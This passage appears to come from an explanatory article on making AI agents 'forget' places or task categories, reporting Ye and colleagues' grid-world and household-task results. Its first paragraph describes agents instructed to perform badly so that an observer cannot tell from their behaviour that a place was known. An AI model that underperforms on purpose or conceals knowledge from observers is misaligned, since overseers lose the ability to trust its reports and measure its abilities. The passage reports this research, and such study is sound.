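In a simple grid world, the agent avoided forgotten places in 98% or 99% of the tests and still completed all its other tasks. An observer who set tasks near a forgotten place saw the agent enter it 1% or 2% of the time, about as often as an agent that had never known the place did. When the agent had to forget a whole environment, it took about 60 steps to finish a task there instead of about 20, because it had instructions to perform badly.

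The instructions can reveal what the agent is supposed to forget. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, the agent must forget a particular cabinet, and the resulting instruction names "cabinet 6". The observer in their setup sees only the agent's behaviour, but anyone who can read the prompt learns what the owner wanted to hide. If the clinic used this method, the agent's instructions might include a rule never to mention Priya's lithium.

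Forgetting a whole category causes a different problem, because the agent has to judge what belongs to it. When Ye and colleagues told agents to forget heating tasks, one running on Claude 3 Haiku still carried out a task to put a hot mug in a cabinet, which required heating the mug. Another, running on GPT-4o mini, refused to place an object in a microwave without turning the microwave on. A developer who told an agent to forget a hazardous branch of chemistry could expect both kinds of mistake.
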